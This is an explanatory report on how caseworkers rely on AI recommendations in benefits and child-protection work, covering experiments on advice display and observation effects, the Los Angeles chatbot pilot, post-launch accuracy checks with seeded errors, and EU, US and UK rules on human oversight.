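Experiments with lay people have had mixed results. Fogliato's comparison found no clear effect on accuracy. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (2023), participants watched contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* and predicted whether they would cooperate. Participants relied significantly more on an algorithm's flags when they saw the flags before the video rather than after it. The algorithm predicted better than they did, so relying on it less probably made their predictions worse.

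Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, cite an earlier experiment on predicting whether defendants would break the terms of their release. Predictions were most accurate, among the displays compared, when people made a first prediction and could then revise it.

A first-answer rule makes most sense where caseworkers are accurate without help. On the easy questions in Los Angeles, it might have prevented many of the errors that wrong suggestions caused. Caseworkers got few of the hard questions right on their own, so a rule that made them stick to their first answers there would do more harm than good. The rule would also take time, because caseworkers would have to answer every question once before using the tool.

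### Showing advice only on selected cases

An agency can also withhold advice when the caseworker is likely to do better without it. Noti and Chen built a system that does this and tested it with 1,096 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker predicted how likely 50 real defendants were to break their release terms.

Participants entered their own prediction first. A second model, trained on 6,250 earlier predictions by other people, then estimated whether the risk algorithm's prediction would be closer to the truth than the participant's. If so, the participant saw the algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. The second model showed the algorithm's prediction in 37% of cases, and it was right about whether to show it 74% of the time.

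The score in the table is one minus the mean squared error of the predictions, so a perfect forecaster would score 1. A false alarm means rating someone who kept to the terms as a likely violator.

| When participants saw the advice | Score | False alarms among people who kept to the terms | Missed violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always, after a first answer | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
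| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |

Showing the advice only in selected cases produced better predictions than showing it every time. Participants also accepted the advice they saw more often (73.5% compared with 30.5%). Acceptance was nearly as high (68.3%) when the system chose cases at random, so people were probably responding mostly to how rarely the advice appeared. An agency can't take high acceptance as a sign that the system is choosing the right cases.

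The higher score also comes with a trade-off between false alarms and missed violators. In the full dataset, about 30% of defendants broke their release terms. Among 1,000 defendants with that violation rate, selective display would produce about 106 fewer false alarms than constant display but miss about 28 more violators. Constant display is therefore better if missing a violator is more than about 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm. A child protection agency might well judge missed cases to be that much worse, because one can lead to a child's death.

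An agency needs a large set of its own caseworkers' first answers, with known outcomes, to build such a system. It is simpler to hide the advice for types of question on which it lowers accuracy in a test. The agency would have to identify those types in advance, and experts can misjudge them, as the auditors in Los Angeles did.

### Being watched

Caseworkers may use the same display differently depending on who can see how they use it. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired about 450 US freelancers through the job site Upwork to each sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. For each image, they chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

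A recruitment specialist would score each worker, and a higher score improved the worker's chance of a second job at double the pay. Almog told a random third of the workers that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, and told the rest that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched answers on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% for unobserved workers, and their final accuracy was 76.4% rather than 79.1%. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, and observed workers were no better at choosing when to switch. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the unobserved workers' switches, the AI's benefit to them fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly what observed workers gained.

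The loss is striking because the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Half of the observed workers also heard that the specialist had been assured of their good record, but this made no difference.

Almog's explanation is that workers feared looking unsure of their own judgement. When workers could choose a strength for the employer to mention in public feedback, 26% of the observed workers chose confidence in their judgement, compared with 12% of the unobserved ones. Almog had told the observed workers that the feedback would mention their AI use and that heavy use might worry employers, so this message may have caused some of the difference.

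The workers had some reason to worry, because when Almog later asked returning workers to score one another, they added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance. In Almog's model, a worker who expects such a penalty switches to the AI's answer only if her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy minus the penalty. With an accuracy of 85% and a penalty of 36 points, that threshold is 49%, so a worker who is 60% sure would keep her answer even though the AI is more likely to be right.

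Fear of blame can also have the opposite effect, pushing decision-makers to follow the advice. The direction may depend on what the observer sees. A recruiter who sees a reliance rate may take it as a sign of weak judgement, but a supervisor who investigates one bad outcome will ask why the caseworker ignored the tool. An agency that plans to show managers each caseworker's override rate should test that change as it would a new display. In any other test, caseworkers in every group should hear the same thing about who will see their answers, and it should match who would see them in the live service.

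### Testing two changes at once

Suppose a benefits agency wants to test two changes: showing links to its policy manual with each recommendation, and requiring caseworkers to answer before they see the AI's recommendation. A *factorial design* tests both by randomly assigning caseworkers to four groups, which get neither change, only the links, only the rule, or both. Half of the caseworkers have links and half don't, so everyone contributes to the estimate of the links' effect, and the same is true for the rule. If scores vary as much as they did in Los Angeles, 246 caseworkers are enough to detect an average effect of five points for either change, while two separate trials would need 492 in total. A fifth group of about 60 caseworkers who get no recommendations would show whether the tool helps at all.

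Each caseworker answers 45 questions, and the evaluator makes the advice wrong on 15 of them. A real tool would make fewer mistakes, but that would leave too few answers with wrong advice to estimate w. The evaluator then calculates T using the real tool's accuracy, here 85%. These results are invented, but the first row is close to what Gosciak and colleagues found.

| Display | c | w | T |
|---|---|---|---|
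| Existing | 79% | 19% | 70.0% |
| Links | 83% | 29% | 74.9% |
| First answer | 74% | 32% | 67.7% |
| Links and first answer | 82% | 38% | 75.4% |

The agency should decide before the trial what would justify each change. For the links, it could require a gain in T that is unlikely to be due to chance and no fall in w. A fall in w would suggest that caseworkers were treating the links as a reason not to check. The first-answer rule will probably lower c, so w has to rise nearly six times as much as c falls to compensate, and the benefit has to justify the extra minutes the rule takes.

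The links pass because they raise T by 4.9 points without the rule and 7.7 points with it, an average gain of 6.3 points with a margin of error of about 3.5. The rule doesn't pass because it lowers T by 2.3 points without links and raises it by only 0.5 with them, an average change of −0.9.

The rule might work better alongside links because caseworkers who disagree with the tool can look up the answer instead of defending their own. But the trial is too small to show this, since the difference between the rule's effects with and without links is 2.8 points, with a margin of error of about 7. The agency should adopt the links now. If it still wants the rule, it can run a second trial among caseworkers who already have links, and adopt the rule only if T rises enough to justify the time.

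## Deciding on deployment and checking performance afterwards

After deciding how to display the advice, an agency has to decide whether to give the tool to all its caseworkers. Before it sees any results, it should write down which ones would justify doing so. By the time results arrive, managers have often paid for the tool and announced it, and almost any evaluation contains at least one encouraging number they can cite. In the Colorado unemployment trial, for example, all eight adjudicators found the tool useful, although it did not measurably improve their work.

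### Thresholds to fix before the results

An agency can work out the minimum augmentation gain from the tool's cost. If a chatbot costs $2 per question and the agency values a corrected answer at $40, T − H must be at least 2/40, or five percentage points, for the tool to pay for itself. The agency also has to decide how sure it wants to be that the true gain meets this minimum. A measured gain of 8 points with a margin of error of 5 could reflect a true gain of only 3. If the agency requires the whole interval to be above five points, a tool with a true gain of 12 would still fail about one time in five at that margin of error, so a strict rule needs a test large enough to shrink the margin.

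A tool can pass that threshold and still mislead many clients' caseworkers. The net share of cases that wrong advice turns from right to wrong is

harm from wrong advice = (1 − A) × (H − w)

where w is caseworkers' accuracy after wrong advice. Suppose the agency will accept 2 such cases in every 100. The last column below applies that ceiling to the accuracy figures that Gosciak and colleagues measured in Los Angeles.

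| Questions | Points lost after a wrong suggestion (H − w) | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy needed to stay under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 81% | 96% |
| Medium | 32 | 56% | 94% |
| Hard | 9 | 17% | 78% |

The ceiling is much stricter than break-even. The argument for a ceiling is that the tool harms different clients from those it helps, and the agency introduced the error. The argument against is that a ceiling can block a very useful tool. This one would block a chatbot that was right 75% of the time on hard questions, even though the chatbot would give about 32 more clients in every 100 a correct answer. A sensible compromise is to apply the ceiling only to the most harmful mistakes, such as telling an eligible family not to apply.

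Gosciak and colleagues suggest perhaps not using a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. That protects clients only if caseworkers answer those questions more accurately without it. If they get 22% right without help, as they did on the hard questions, a ban would leave most clients with a wrong answer.

An agency should also account for uncertainty when it checks limits for particular groups of clients. Suppose caseworkers' accuracy on clients who don't speak English must not fall by more than five points. If a test measures a change of +1 with a margin of error of 7, the range runs from −6 to +8, so the test has not shown that the tool meets the limit. If the agency treats "no significant harm" as a pass, the tools tested on the fewest people will be the easiest to approve, because small tests are less likely to detect harm. The agency should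 treat an unclear result as a reason for more testing.

The tool should meet all these thresholds on test cases first, because a wrong answer there hurts nobody. A pilot then has to show that the tool is about as accurate on the questions staff really ask, and that they use it. Before putting the tool into general use, the agency also needs a comparison with offices that don't have it, which it can get cheaply by introducing the tool to offices in random order.

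### What the Los Angeles pilot added

The chatbot behind the Los Angeles experiment also had a 14-week pilot. Nava, its developer, added it to Benefit Navigator, a website that caseworkers use to check which benefits and tax credits a client might get. Chen and colleagues report that the pilot included 61 caseworkers in six organisations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, and they entered an average of 14 prompts each.

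That is one prompt a week. If all 61 had access, about 40 people used the chatbot and asked it some 560 questions in total. That share of users is respectable, since only 35% of staff at the GSA, the US government's property and purchasing agency, tried its internal chatbot in the first five weeks. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the periods differ and the GSA counted its whole workforce.) But a tool can't improve accuracy much if caseworkers seldom use it. If they use a chatbot for one question in ten and gain 24 points on those, their accuracy across all questions rises by 2.4 points. A test that shows everyone a suggestion on every question can't measure how much low use reduces the gain.

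Use also fell over time and varied between sites. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), written from interviews and usage data before the final evaluation, lists several reasons why people didn't use it or stopped:

- Some ran benefit checks only once or twice a month and forgot that the chatbot existed.
- Some felt they already knew the answer, or found it quicker to give the client a phone number.
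- It had no information about local shelters, hotlines or agencies.
- They worried that its rules were out of date and wanted to see when each answer was last updated.
- They were used to checking each programme's official website.

These reasons call for different responses. Nava could add local listings and dates, and a reminder might help those who forgot. But a caseworker who skips the chatbot on questions she can already answer may be using it well, since wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. The agency could give such caseworkers a short test on the topics they say they know. If they score well, the agency has no reason to push them to use the tool more.

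The heaviest users worked at sites where staff took an active part in training, managers kept encouraging use, and colleagues helped one another. Sites that handle quick intakes used the chatbot more than sites that manage long-term cases. Training may have increased use, or more enthusiastic sites may have both trained more and used the chatbot more. Either way, an agency that pilots a tool only with enthusiastic volunteers will overestimate how much everyone else will use it.

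Caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot were mixed. Forty percent would have recommended it to colleagues, and the overall score of 11 (the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors) implies that 29% were detractors. The answers were written at a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade, so clients may struggle to understand any that caseworkers paste into messages.

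The pilot does not seem to have produced a measure of T. The published 40% improvement in accuracy matches the randomised experiment, not the pilot. The results on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier were inconclusive, partly because few people completed the final survey. Experts could have estimated the chatbot's accuracy on real questions to within about six percentage points by checking 200 randomly chosen prompts. If they had also recorded what the caseworker told the client, the pilot would have given an estimate of T for those questions.

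### What can change after launch

New rules can make a correct tool wrong as soon as they take effect. Gosciak and colleagues note that H.R. 1, a recent federal law, removed SNAP eligibility for many immigrants, including refugees and people granted asylum. A chatbot that still relied on the old manual would tell caseworkers that these clients qualify. The answers to test questions also go out of date, so an agency that reuses last year's answers could mark the outdated chatbot as correct. Nobody seems to have measured how the change in the law affected caseworkers' accuracy.

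*Model updates and faults* change the advice itself. Researchers have measured a fault in a public service, the distorted risk scores at the Allegheny County hotline. Less is known about how a routine model update affects caseworkers. An update can raise A without raising T, so before switching, the agency should test both the new version and how well staff catch its mistakes.

A different case mix can shrink the gain even if the tool and the staff stay the same. On the Los Angeles figures, a chatbot that is right 85% of the time raises accuracy by about 20 points if half the questions are easy and half are hard. If staff start using it routinely for simple questions, so that 90% are easy, the gain falls below 6 points. This drop is calculated from test results, not observed in a live service.

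The public-service evidence so far points, if anything, away from *growing deference*, meaning that staff check less as they get used to a tool. Use of the chatbot fell during the pilot, and the risk score's influence in the large western county faded after the first months. In the Los Angeles test, agreement with the suggestions didn't change significantly over 45 questions, though one sitting is too short to show what would happen over a year of use. People often worry about growing deference in casework, but they infer it mostly from laboratory studies and from jobs such as flying.

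The evidence on *loss of unassisted skill* also comes from other fields, mainly medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations that Polish doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of these examinations before and 22% after. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall. A caseworker who stops looking up rules could plausibly forget them, but she might also learn rules from the chatbot's answers.

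### Three checks on a tool in use

An agency can detect most of these changes with three routine checks, which measure different things.

The simplest way to check whether caseworkers' accuracy without advice (H) has changed since launch is to hide the advice at first in a small random share of cases. The caseworker records an answer, then sees the recommendation and may revise her answer, so the client still benefits from the tool. The first answers give a current estimate of H, which the agency should compare with H from before the launch as well as with accuracy when caseworkers see the advice (T). Suppose T stays at 80% while H falls from 70% to 62%. The tool's gain appears to grow from 10 points to 18, but clients get no more correct decisions than before, and the office would make more errors if the system went down. Any test used to track accuracy should repeat some questions from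 year to year, provided the rules haven't changed, so that a harder caseload doesn't look like a loss of skill.

The second check is to have experts re-decide a random sample of finished cases without seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's decision. The sample must include cases where the caseworker followed the advice. States already do something similar for SNAP payments every month, so they would mainly need to add the tool's recommendation to the record of each review. Small samples will miss gradual decline. With 100 cases and a T of 80%, the margin of error is about eight points, and reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 cases in each period.

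This review also provides little evidence of how well staff catch errors. If the tool is right 95% of the time, a sample of 400 cases contains only about 20 wrong recommendations. The third check is therefore to put deliberately wrong recommendations in test cases about fictional clients, never in a real person's file. Staff should know that the agency does this, but not which cases are tests. The errors should come from the tool's past mistakes, since invented ones may be too easy to spot.

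Suppose caseworkers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors, or 80%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) = 0.10

so the true catch rate is probably between 70% and 90%. That assumes 60 independent results. If 20 caseworkers see three errors each, and some people are much more careful than others, the margin might be nearer 12 points. Halving it from 10 to 5 takes about 246 errors, which the agency could nearly reach by pooling four quarterly rounds of 60.

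Whether a margin of error of ten points is good enough depends on the decision. If a tool is right 95% of the time and caseworkers catch 80% of its errors, they will accept wrong advice in about 1 case in 100, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5. That is below a ceiling of 2 in 100. If the tool is right only 85% of the time, the same catch rate gives 3 in 100, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5, so the agency can't be sure whether it has met the ceiling. These figures slightly overstate the harm, because caseworkers would have got some of those cases wrong anyway. Sixty errors are also too few for spotting trends, since comparing two rounds of that size would reliably reveal only a fall of at least about 23 points in the catch rate.

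The agency should decide in advance how it will respond to each result. For example, if the catch rate falls below 70%, it could withdraw the tool for easy questions until it has retrained staff or improved the display.

### Why rare errors are hard to learn from

Caseworkers who rarely use a tool have few chances to learn its weaknesses. At the pilot's rate of one prompt a week, a caseworker with a 98% accurate chatbot would get a wrong answer about once a year, and she would learn from it only if she noticed the error or someone told her. If she did as well as the Los Angeles caseworkers, who answered correctly after 18.5% of wrong suggestions, she would catch an error about once every five years.

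She can't learn much from her good experiences either. A chatbot that was only 81% accurate would still give fourteen correct answers in a row about 5% of the time, and the average user entered only fourteen prompts in the whole pilot. So even with a perfect memory, she couldn't distinguish an excellent tool from a mediocre one from her own experience. She would also need to see several mistakes of the same kind to learn what a typical one looks like.

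An agency can learn faster than a single caseworker by pooling what its staff see. Forty caseworkers who each enter 14 prompts will receive about 11 wrong answers from a 98% accurate chatbot. If experts find those errors in the random review and the agency circulates them, everyone can learn from them. Seeded errors also provide practice, as long as caseworkers are told immediately afterwards which recommendations were wrong. But frequent seeding can make the tool seem worse than it is and lead staff to reject good advice. Each round should therefore include plenty of correct recommendations, and the agency should also track how often caseworkers reject them.

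### What the law asks of human oversight

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online guide to the Act, gives the amended text, which requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Under the Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

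None of this requires anyone to measure T. Article 14 requires two people to separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems. This is its closest provision to a numerical standard, but it sets the number of reviewers rather than how often they must be correct. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy from the system itself, which concerns A. The text doesn't state that an agency must measure oversight to know whether it is effective, though one could argue this.

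Warning caseworkers about a tool's limits is a weak substitute for measurement, because such warnings don't reliably improve decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that by concentrating on providers the Act does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance, but in Los Angeles, caseworkers with a good chatbot lost more accuracy by rejecting its right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. A provider could meet the duty with warnings that make this problem worse.

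These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready. It also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to take measures that support their understanding. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities. That deadline is for systems already in use when the rules start, so some benefits tools may run for years before the oversight rules apply to them.

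In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to manage "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21 (2025). The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, considering expected real-world outcomes, then monitor them, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight. An agency could meet the testing requirement by measuring T, but the memorandum doesn't require it to. The memorandum also doesn't bind the state and county offices that decide SNAP claims or the nonprofits that help people apply.

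*Humans in the Lead*, a guide from LOTI, London's local-government technology office, explains that UK data protection law restricts "solely automated" decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes some of those restrictions. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. An agency could show that its caseworkers read each file and have the authority to disagree with the AI without showing that they catch any of its errors. Like the EU and US rules, the Act doesn't require agencies to measure how accurate caseworkers' decisions are when they use AI recommendations.

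### Can oversight rules legitimise bad tools?

Ben Green, a US scholar of government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight of these algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people to judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly. A government can then defend a flawed tool by pointing to the person who supervises it. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who bought the tool or the company that built it. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence.

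Green proposes requiring evidence that oversight works, not taking people out of the process. The proposal is therefore compatible with the best reply to it, which is that people sometimes do correct algorithms. Call workers in Allegheny County did so when they investigated children whose faulty scores were far too low. Removing those workers because oversight often fails elsewhere would have left nobody to notice the errors. The county could have met Green's requirement, but an agency whose caseworkers catch one error in five would struggle to.

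A second reply is that oversight may fail because of working conditions as well as how people think, and an agency can change working conditions. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) studies this possibility in Poland's public employment services. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, every employment office had to use a profiling tool between 2014 and 2019 to help decide what support unemployed people could get. Before that, staff judged need using broad legal categories such as long-term unemployment, and critics accused them of giving more skilled people preferential access.

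Staff still took part in the decision, but an article published by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's assigned category. Unemployed people tried to game the system instead. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the computer's result was final in many areas. In others it was one part of a wider assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person's wishes.

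Sztandar-Sztanderska identifies policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself as influences on how staff oversaw the tool. Wagner and colleagues (2025) raise similar questions about any human check on automated decisions, including whether reviewers have enough time, what data they can see, which options they have and who is liable. An agency can answer these questions for each office before it blames caseworkers for missing errors. A reviewer who has four minutes to check a 55-page file may not do much better by being more vigilant.

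In Poland, the same tool worked differently from one office to another under the same national rules, so an agency's average result may not hold for each office. Spreading sixty seeded errors over ten offices would leave six per office, and at a catch rate of 80%, each office's result would have a margin of error of about 32 percentage points. To find the offices where oversight has failed, the agency would have to concentrate its tests where staff have the least time or the least freedom to disagree with the tool.
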